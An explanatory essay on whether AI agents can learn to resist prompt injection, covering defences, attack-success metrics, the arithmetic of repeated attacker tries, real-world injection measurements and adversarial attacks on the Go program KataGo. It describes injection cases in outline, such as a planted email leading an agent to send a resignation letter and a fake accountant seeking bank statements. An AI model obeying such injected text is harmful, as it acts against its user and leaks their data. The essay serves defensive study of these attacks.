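# Whether AI agents can learn to resist manipulation, and whether persistent attackers can defeat that learning

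## How agents are manipulated and what the two sides expect

An AI agent uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing web pages, sending email or running code. Most agents today are built around a large language model. To do their work, agents must read material that strangers wrote, and some strangers include text meant to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attack is "indirect" when the text arrives through a web page, an email, a file or the output of a tool. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls the indirect kind agent hijacking. NIST's examples of the harm include an agent sending out its user's private data, or downloading and running malicious code.

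Developers look for such attacks, change their agents so that the attacks stop working, and release them again. One side of the debate expects this cycle to make agents steadily harder to fool. The other side doubts that it will ever make them safe, because attackers can keep trying for as long as they like, while defenders have to block every route of attack.

Suppose Marta asks her inbox assistant to list the unread messages that need an answer. One message is from a stranger posing as her company's accountant. Most of it is about an invoice, but in one paragraph the stranger addresses the assistant and claims that Marta has already agreed to send last quarter's bank statements to an outside address. A human assistant would probably check with her. The software assistant has Marta's request, the stranger's email and a tool for sending mail all available at once. If it treats the paragraph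 as part of its job, it will send the statements, and the list it gives Marta may not mention that it did.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar test on the agent in the company's Atlas browser. OpenAI's attack software planted an email in a test inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, treated its contents as an instruction and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

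### Why an agent confuses its user with a stranger

A language model receives text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all go into that sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why this makes prompt injection a harder problem than SQL injection, an older attack that it resembles. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, for example, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no such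 separation. David C therefore calls them "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that someone who lacks a model's privileges can talk the model into using them.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which label it as the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool, and they train the model to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much models rely on these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a small classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which tag it had received. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then wrapped an entire conversation about gardening in tags for user text. Style outweighed the tags for passages that resembled the model's private reasoning, which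 the classifier rated as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, against 2% for user text.

The same measure predicted whether attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the model's confusion about the source was lowest to 70% when it was highest.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can resist an injected command. If it resists because it registers the text as coming from a web page, the wording should make no difference. If it resists because the command resembles attacks from its training, an unfamiliar attack may get through. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on the second, and they cite models with near-perfect benchmark scores that human attackers later defeated.

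Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) reports that a change to the architecture improved both this separation and resistance to prompt injection in single-exchange tests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists such separation as a key research problem, but adds "if attainable".

Even a clean partition would not stop some attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no disguised command, and whether it is an attack depends on whether the approval really happened. An agent that ignored every such statement would be of little use for handling refunds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*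 (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (deceiving people into doing what an attacker wants), so spotting them is about as hard as spotting a lie.

### Four kinds of adaptation

Adaptation here means any change that makes an agent harder to manipulate, made after someone has seen attacks on it. The four kinds differ a good deal in who learns and how long the learning takes.

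Retraining happens between releases. In adversarial training, the developer gathers attacks through red teaming, in which people or software attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and then trains the next model to resist them. The resistance is stored in the model's weights and reaches every user at once, but it takes months to arrive. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company has trained each production model since GPT-5.3 using progressively stronger attack models, and that each release has been more robust than the last. It compares GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

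Training a model on more attacks does not always make it more resistant. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH retrained a small model separately on the output of two attack tools, one of which had produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model with the larger training set did worse against new attacks. At its weakest, it was manipulated in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers suspect that the attack tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small test, though the pattern held in three of the four setups they tried. The result is consistent with Ye and colleagues' concern that models memorise attacks.

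Developers can update safeguards faster because this does not require a new model. Safeguards are protections around the model, such as filters that screen incoming text, monitors that watch what the agent does, and requests for the user's confirmation. The developer or the business that runs the agent still does the learning. OpenAI uses records of successful attacks both to update safeguards and to retrain models. Filters are the weakest of these safeguards. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly, and OpenAI finds that products that classify inputs as malicious or ordinary usually miss fully developed social engineering.

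An agent can also learn without changes to its model's weights, by keeping notes on earlier encounters and consulting them before it acts. This allows it to learn from each attack and adapt to a single user's wishes. In *AgentAntibody*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a system that starts with an empty memory and adds to it when the user marks an action as harmful. On average, 35.0% of the first five attacks succeeded, compared with 6.1% of the first 80. However, attackers may also be able to write to the memory. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) warns that poisoned entries can compromise an agent across sessions, but also notes that updating the weights instead means retraining whenever the attacks or the underlying model change.

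The last kind, a system-level defence, is redesign of the agent's permissions. The people who build the system learn that the model is fallible and use ordinary software to limit what it can do. This tends to be slow, because it can mean rebuilding a product and making it less convenient, but a well-chosen limit also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. If Marta's assistant needed her approval to send files to a new address, the false accountant could fully persuade the model and still get nothing unless she approved the request. David C recommends that while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. Limits can also fail. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, told Kevin Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, that lists of approved commands had sometimes made attacks easier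 because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

### How testers measure resistance

How resistant an agent appears depends heavily on the kind of attack used to test it. A static attack is fixed in advance, whereas an attacker revises an adaptive attack based on how the defence works or responds. In January 2025, NIST reported that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor, but that the success rate "increased dramatically" when testers developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later found the same gap between static and adaptive attacks in published defences, most of whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks.

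The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of individual attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once. The second figure can be much higher when the attacker gets many tries at each scenario. OpenAI publishes both kinds. Its attack model GPT-Red succeeded in 0.05% of its direct injection attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found a working attack in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1. Comparing these two numbers directly would give a badly distorted idea of the progress between the models.

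A success rate also means little without the attack budget, which is the number of attempts (usually written k) or the amount of computation the attacker may use. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes results showing that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15.

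The researchers in Zorz's report also built a training method, PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding techniques it has not used before. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against the resulting agents in under half a percent of attempts. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of scenarios, or four out of 40. Some of that difference comes from persistence and some from the choice of scenarios, since the researchers picked those 40 because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected model on them. The test cannot separate the two effects.

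Researchers disagree about how much computation a fair test should allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should not restrict it, because the aim is to learn whether a defence works, not how much trouble it causes the attacker. They accept that a defence may rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount exceeds what current technology can deliver. A defence that a cluster of processors could break in a few days would not meet this standard.

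### Who expects what

OpenAI states the hopeful view most clearly, though it wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expected a fast response loop, in which its own software finds attacks and the company trains against them, to "continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time". In March 2026 it went further and predicted that a maximally intelligent model would "resist social engineering better than a human agent", but added that such a model would not always be feasible or affordable.

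In the same month as OpenAI's first statement, David C of the NCSC warned that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, and advised organisations to work on reducing its likelihood and impact. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, was more doubtful about the response loop itself. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Beatrice Nolan (2025) reports Eriksen's view that automated attack-hunting can catch obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic".

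Schneier's view partly supports each side. He writes that preventing manipulation is "impossible in the general case", but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases." The first commenter on his post disputed the impossibility. The commenter objected that the paper Schneier had linked was about users who attack a model directly, and that a model with a different architecture might not have the weakness at all.

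Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an attacker can invent circumstances in which a harmful request looks legitimate, and that an agent that cannot check them must either trust some false claims or reject some true ones. Their argument does not depend on today's architecture. They add that this trade-off "does not mean defenses are futile". More checking helps, but they expect that a fully autonomous agent will always face the trade-off.

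Neither side claims that an agent can be perfectly secure. They disagree about whether the remaining risk will shrink enough to be acceptable, and about which attackers to consider when judging that. OpenAI writes about risk across all its users and about making attacks "increasingly difficult and costly", which is a sensible goal if most attackers give up when attacks take more effort or money. David C starts from the worst outcome, assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use, and argues that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if that would be intolerable. Both can be right about the same agent. A small chance of failure may be acceptable for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but not for one that can empty a bank account and faces a patient, well-funded adversary.

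The programmer Simon Willison (2026) takes a position between the two sides. In a public challenge, some 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. Willison sees this as a sign that the laboratories' training has made such attacks much harder. He still advises against using an agent anywhere that a successful injection could do irreversible damage, since someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

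## The argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once

Willison's warning about irreversible damage draws on an argument much older than AI agents. An attacker who fails can usually try again, but the defender may lose what they are protecting to a single successful attack.

The best-known version of this argument comes from the Provisional IRA, an Irish republican paramilitary group. On 12 October 1984, a bomb it had planted more than three weeks earlier exploded at the Grand Hotel in Brighton, England, where the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. The explosion killed five people but left Thatcher unhurt. In a statement that day, the IRA said it had been unlucky, but "we have only to be lucky once, you will have to be lucky always".

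Computer security has a version of this argument based on the number of bugs in large programs. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) imagined an attacker called Paddy and a defender called Brian searching the same software. Brian has far more testers, and after a year he has found 100,000 bugs to Paddy's one. But the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 10%, which implies that the software contains about a million bugs. Brian will find it within ten years, but by then Paddy will have found nine more. Anderson wrote that Paddy "has thermodynamics on his side", as long as the software has so many flaws that different testers find different ones.

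In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), the security writer Richard Bejtlich could assume that his readers knew this problem as the defender's dilemma. He described it in a company network, where an intruder who breaks into one machine can usually reach the rest. Libicki, Ablon and Webb later titled a RAND report on cybersecurity *The Defender's Dilemma* (2015).

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

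Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that no try affects any other. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%, the attacker has an even chance of success after 69 tries and a 95% chance after 299. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, an even chance takes 693 tries. For small p, the number of tries needed for an even chance is roughly 0.69 divided by p, so an agent that is ten times harder to fool forces the attacker to make ten times as many tries. The extra tries matter much more to an attacker who writes each email by hand than to one whose software writes and sends them.

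The same formula applies to a defender who has to cover many routes. Marta's assistant might read emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages, in any language, and each combination of source and language gives an attacker another route. If there are 100 routes and the defense on each has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that to 99% would require a 99.99% chance on each route.

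### When the defender learns

These formulas keep p fixed, but developers who retrain their agents are trying to lower it. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 tries in each period between releases, p starts at 1%, and the developer learns enough from each period to halve p before the next. The expected number of successes is 10 in the first period, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, and the expected total never exceeds 20, however many periods follow.

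Learning on this scale does not protect the early users. If the attacker makes 1,000 tries in the first period, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 23,000. But after ten periods, the expected number of future successes is only about 0.02, so there is roughly a 2% chance that the attacker will ever succeed again. Someone who waits until then to give the agent access to a bank account takes a far smaller risk than someone who does so at the start.

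This result depends on how p falls. The table gives the running total of expected successes under five assumptions, each with 1,000 tries per period.

| How p changes | After 10 periods | After 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Halves every period | 20 | 20 |
| Halves until it reaches 0.01%, then stays there | 20 | 29 |
| Halves, but a new kind of attack returns it to 1% every ten periods | 20 | 200 |
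| Falls to a half of 1%, then a third, then a quarter, and so on | 29 | 52 |

The total stops growing only in the second row. In the last row, p approaches zero, but so slowly that the successes keep adding up without limit. The attacker can also speed up by doubling the number of tries each period. If p halves each period, the attacker can then expect ten successes in every period, indefinitely.

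After ten periods, three of the five rows have the same total. A developer could therefore see rapid improvement over ten releases and still not know whether the agent would become safe, retain a small permanent risk, or suffer an unexpected setback in the eleventh.

Much of the dispute about agents is over which row describes them. OpenAI's hope for a fast response loop is closest to steady halving, though the company does not expect the risk to vanish. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument implies a floor, because an agent that cannot check a stranger's claims will always accept some false ones. Adam Gavish of Google's security team describes something more like the repeated resets. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), he writes that injection is not "the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on", because increasingly autonomous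 agents and a wide range of content keep changing what attackers can try.

### Whether weaknesses run out

Steady progress towards zero is easier to believe in if an agent has a limited number of weaknesses. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out what follows from a limited number in the case of ordinary software. They asked how many zero-days an attacker could expect to hold, meaning flaws that the defenders have not discovered. In their model, a program has N flaws, the attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D. The expected number of zero-days is then:

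E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of flaws the defender has missed. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. The figure rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all ten. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first, while the defender is still missing many flaws, and later help the defender, who has few left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. A complete wall is worth much more than twice as much as half a wall, because an invader can walk around the half.

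Anderson's example fits the same formula. With a million flaws, one found by Paddy and 100,000 found by Brian, Paddy can expect to hold 0.9 zero-days. Brian has found 100,000 times as many flaws as Paddy, but that is still only a tenth of the total. The two accounts differ over longer periods. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that discoveries accumulate at a constant rate, so Brian would have found all million flaws after ten years and Paddy would have no zero-days left. If Brian instead finds a tenth of the remaining flaws each year, about 35% will still be unknown to him after ten years. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered diminishing returns like these and concluded that the basic pattern still holds, so the defender's advantage would arrive later.

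Their model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. They write that defence wins decisively in the long run if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

It isn't clear that agents meet these conditions. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave social engineering attacks to future work, and prompt injection increasingly resembles those attacks. In their model, an attacker can't use a flaw that the defender has found. But training an agent on an attack only makes the agent less likely to fall for it, and a reworded version may still work. Developers also keep giving agents new tools and new things to read, which creates new weaknesses.

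There could still be far fewer basic tricks than ways to word them. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected from the web. That is encouraging, but it may only mean that most people who write injections copy them and have had little reason to invent better ones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that the defender does better when the two sides' discoveries overlap more. A developer's attack software is therefore most valuable when it finds the tricks that real attackers would find, and a long list of other successful attacks is a poor substitute.

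### What the argument takes for granted

The one-success argument applies at full strength only if each attempt takes few resources and has the same chance of success regardless of how the others turned out. The attacker must also go unpunished for failed attempts, the defender must learn nothing from them, and a single success must be enough.

Independence is the easiest of these assumptions to check. Suppose testers report that 1% of single attempts succeed. If every agent has a 1% chance of being fooled each time, 69 tries give the attacker an even chance against any of them. But if one agent in a hundred always falls for the attack and the rest never do, 69 tries against an agent chosen at random are no better than one. Real results seem to lie somewhere between. Schneier quotes a 0.2% chance per attempt for Claude Opus 5. Testers found that 15 attempts raised the attacker's chance to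 2.0%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to about 3.0%.

Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that favours the attacker. Someone who studies why the first 50 emails failed may write a better fifty-first. In that case p rises during the attack, and a formula that uses the first attempt's p underestimates the attacker's chance of success.

Whether one success is enough depends on what the agent can do. If it can send Marta's bank statements to a stranger, the false accountant needs only one mistake. If he must also get past a filter and then a confirmation request, he has to succeed three times in a row, and with a 10% chance at each stage, his overall chance per try is 0.1%.

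### Whether attackers get caught

Bejtlich replied to the defender's dilemma by arguing that intruders have one too. The defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding, and an intruder who spreads through a network leaves more signs. He wrote that "the bigger the incident, the more likely someone is going to notice."

Detection could greatly reduce a persistent attacker's chance of success. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and gets the attacker caught with probability d, and that either outcome ends the contest. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then p / (p + d). If p is 0.1% and d is 1%, that chance is about 9%, however many times the attacker is willing to try. Without detection, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually.

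Something similar happened after the Brighton bombing. Detectives matched a palm print on a hotel registration card to the bomber, Patrick Magee. Police arrested him in Glasgow the following June along with four other IRA members, one of whom was carrying a list of places to bomb. Thatcher had to be lucky against Magee's group only until those arrests.

This works only if detection ends the attempts, and an attacker who writes to an agent is harder to stop than one who rents a hotel room. Blocking the false accountant's address does little if he can open another account in a minute. Bejtlich also stressed that detection depends on how much defenders can see, which security teams often do not control.

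Evidence from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, suggests that attackers there have had little to fear. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), of the security company Radware, searched the site for text that is hidden from people but visible to agents. They found 43 attacks in bug reports and proposed code changes. When they checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 were still online and unaltered, some of them months old, and only one of the targeted projects had removed the text. Thirty-five of the attacks came from accounts that still existed, with a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack. Attackers who expected punishment would probably have used newer accounts.

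Agents could raise the chance of detection by reporting the injections they find, but they differ widely in how often they do. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models in a simulation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pointed out the injection in 24 cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in three. Claude Opus 5.5 never obeyed an injection but never pointed one out either, and in 22 cases it returned no answer. An agent that resists an attack without reporting it protects its user but doesn't alert anyone to the attacker.

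### Whether attacks pay

Most internet users get through each year apparently unharmed, although most must have some weak point that a determined attacker could exploit. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that this is because someone who attacks people in bulk has to make money on average. Knowing the name of a user's dog might occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

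A mass attack pays only if p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance that a try succeeds, V is the value of a success and c is the cost of a try. Suppose that stealing from one agent's user brings in $500 on average and each tailored attempt costs $1. The attack makes money as long as p is above 0.2%. If a developer cuts p from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs ten times as many tries per success and now loses money on average, which is a reason to stop. This is why a modest improvement can matter so much to the average user, even though it only delays a success according to the formula for repeated tries.

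The economic reply is weaker for agents than it was for passwords in 2011, because both V and c are moving in the attacker's favour. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of the public web for injections and noted that more capable AI systems are more valuable targets and that attackers have begun automating their work with agents, which lowers the cost of an attack. The reply also applies only to attackers who seek many victims. A foreign intelligence service that wants one minister's email does not need an attack that is profitable across a million inboxes.

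### How often agents meet injections

If most attacks are unprofitable, agents should rarely encounter serious ones. Several measurements from 2026 suggest that they rarely do on the open web.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for about 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The sites' own operators had placed about four-fifths of them. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. More than half were meant to disrupt AI readers, for instance by telling them to output random numbers, and many others were meant to discourage copying or expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's private instructions.

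Google's search of the same archive also turned up mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and text meant to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at data theft were crude. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Google gave no count of malicious pages, so the category may have grown from a small base. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on multiple domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, but that neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

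A website could also show an attack only to agents, so a user who opened the same page would see nothing wrong. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested for this by requesting pages from 4,705 popular sites, both as an ordinary browser and under the name of an AI agent. Four sites sent agents text written for AI systems but did not send it to browsers. Three of these texts were documentation or an introduction to it, and the fourth was a bank's sponsored copy on a major news publisher's site.

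Attacks on GitHub are even rarer, but much more carefully targeted. The 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found came from 142.7 million items, about one in 3.3 million. Of these, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project was running, and 19 appeared in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's configuration. The most common goal was stealing secrets. This pattern is roughly what Florêncio and Herley's reasoning would predict, with careful effort going to the few targets that might be worth it. Some of the attackers may have been researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that security testers favour. One account made eleven of the 43 attacks, all of which asked agents to promote its projects.

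Injections seem to be much more common in job applications. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined about 200,000 real résumés and found hidden injections in about 1% of them, a share that had risen noticeably over the previous one to two years. That is about 30,000 times the rate of attacks on GitHub. The comparison is loose, because more than 90% of the résumé injections contained no explicit instruction and an injection didn't have to steal anything to be counted. Still, the incentives clearly differ. Applicants are already sending the document, and adding a hidden line takes almost no effort and could help them get a job.

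None of these studies covers private email, which Marta's false accountant would use. Even a low rate per page can also add up to many encounters. If a million agents each read 100 random pages a day from the archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, together they would encounter about 800 pages with injections daily, nearly all of them harmless.

The injections usually failed when tested. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise web pages containing injections, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, the attacks failed against every model except GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model of the kind that projects might choose to sort every new bug report. Luna obeyed eight of the 43 attacks, one of them only in part. Each model responded once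 to each attack, and nobody rewrote an attack after it failed, so the replay corresponds to k = 1 in the formula for repeated tries.

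## Go programs retrained against the opponents that beat them

The board game Go provides a cleaner test of repeated retraining than AI agents do because every game ends in a win or a loss, the rules stay the same, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Two linked studies tested attacks on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, as first its developer and then the researchers retrained it. The experiments took place between 2022 and 2024, before most of today's agents existed.

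In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches through possible continuations before it moves. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. The version from December 2023 needs about 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

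### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones once it won often enough.

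Training the researchers' first attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the patched program, the new attacker used a completely different method.

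The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture.

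The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs, who can defend the ring by capturing the group inside it first. It won only because KataGo misjudged this one kind of position. People could also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

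### Old attacks stopped and new ones worked

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023 this had worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

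In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack, one commenter said that KataGo might have either one or two bugs that retraining could remove, or "a huge field of miscalibrations" that would always allow someone to train a new attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences relevant to this question in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*.

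One method was the developer's own, in which the program practised from prepared positions. The developer had by then used it for much longer, in a few tenths of a percent of games. The original attacker could no longer beat the resulting networks at all.

The researchers also ran nine rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the attacker, a far larger share than its developer had used. The final version lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained against. It was slightly weaker than before at ordinary Go but still far stronger than any human.

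The remaining defence was a new network design. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested this might be why the network misjudged large rings. The researchers replaced it with a transformer, the design behind most language models, and trained the new program from scratch. The new program won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

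All three defences failed against newly trained attackers. The table gives the results and each attacker's total training computation as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before retraining, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
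| Prepared positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Same attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Attacker from outside the nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
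| Transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is misleading because the transformer program had received only 563 processor-days of training, and the attacker's total includes all its earlier training against KataGo. Adapting the attacker to the transformer took 409 processor-days.

Nearly all the successful new attacks used rings again. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a human would defend against all of them the same way. The exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. A rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer later found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so retraining probably hadn't created this weakness.

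Attackers of language agents may also have only a few basic tricks, which they reword in many ways. Even so, the Go results suggest that training against some versions of a trick may not protect an agent from others. KataGo trained against many versions of the known ring trick, but what it learned carried over poorly to new ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, since an opponent with the same habits gives a program little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions.

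### Whether attacks became more expensive

The computation needed to adapt an attacker to KataGo's public versions did not rise steadily, although optimists about agents expect each round of retraining to make the next successful attack harder to find. The attacker that beat the December 2023 version needed 1,098 processor-days of training beyond what it inherited from the May 2023 attacker. In February 2024, the developer added positions from that attack and the gift attack to KataGo's practice games. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games. But Tseng and colleagues then adapted the May 2023 attacker again with only 293 processor-days of further training, which would take a machine with eight such processors about five weeks.

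This does not mean that attacks were needing less computation over time. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attacker had learned slowly because of its long training programme and bad luck, and that the December version was no harder to beat. The comparison also depends on whether the attacker's earlier training is counted. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, says that the new attacks required more computation than those on the undefended KataGo. For the ring attackers, the total did rise, from 2,223 processor-days for the original to 3,671 for the one that beat the May 2024 version. But the computation used to train KataGo nearly doubled over the same period, so the attacker's total hardly changed as a proportion of KataGo's.

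The nine rounds give the optimists better evidence. In the first round, the attacker took 238 processor-days of training to reach the stage of playing KataGo at 1,024 visits. In the ninth, it took 1,005 processor-days to reach only 512 visits. The comparison is rough because the researchers changed their training settings and stopping rules. The attackers from outside the nine rounds also did worse when KataGo searched more. One won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

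Over the nine rounds, the researchers used 282 processor-days to train the defender and 5,114 to train attackers, about 18 times as much. This reverses the usual picture, in which attacking takes fewer resources than defending. But a developer who wants to fix weaknesses before anyone else exploits them still needs enough compute to find them as well as to retrain the defender.

A failed search for an attack may also give false reassurance. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a method that worked. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly, so a developer who stopped after round eight might have concluded that KataGo had become resistant. But the ninth attacker beat every earlier version of KataGo, including the ones from those three rounds, even when they searched heavily.

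Pelrine also had mixed results when he tried to copy the newer attacks by hand. He needed more than 20 tries to beat the December 2023 version at 512 visits with one ring attack. With a larger ring, he beat the same version at 4,096 visits on his third try.

Wang and colleagues thought that much more retraining could plausibly make KataGo impractical to exploit. The later results do not rule this out. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go program. They see two ways to achieve this: finding attacks more efficiently, and improving training so that the program learns more from each attack.

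### Work since these experiments

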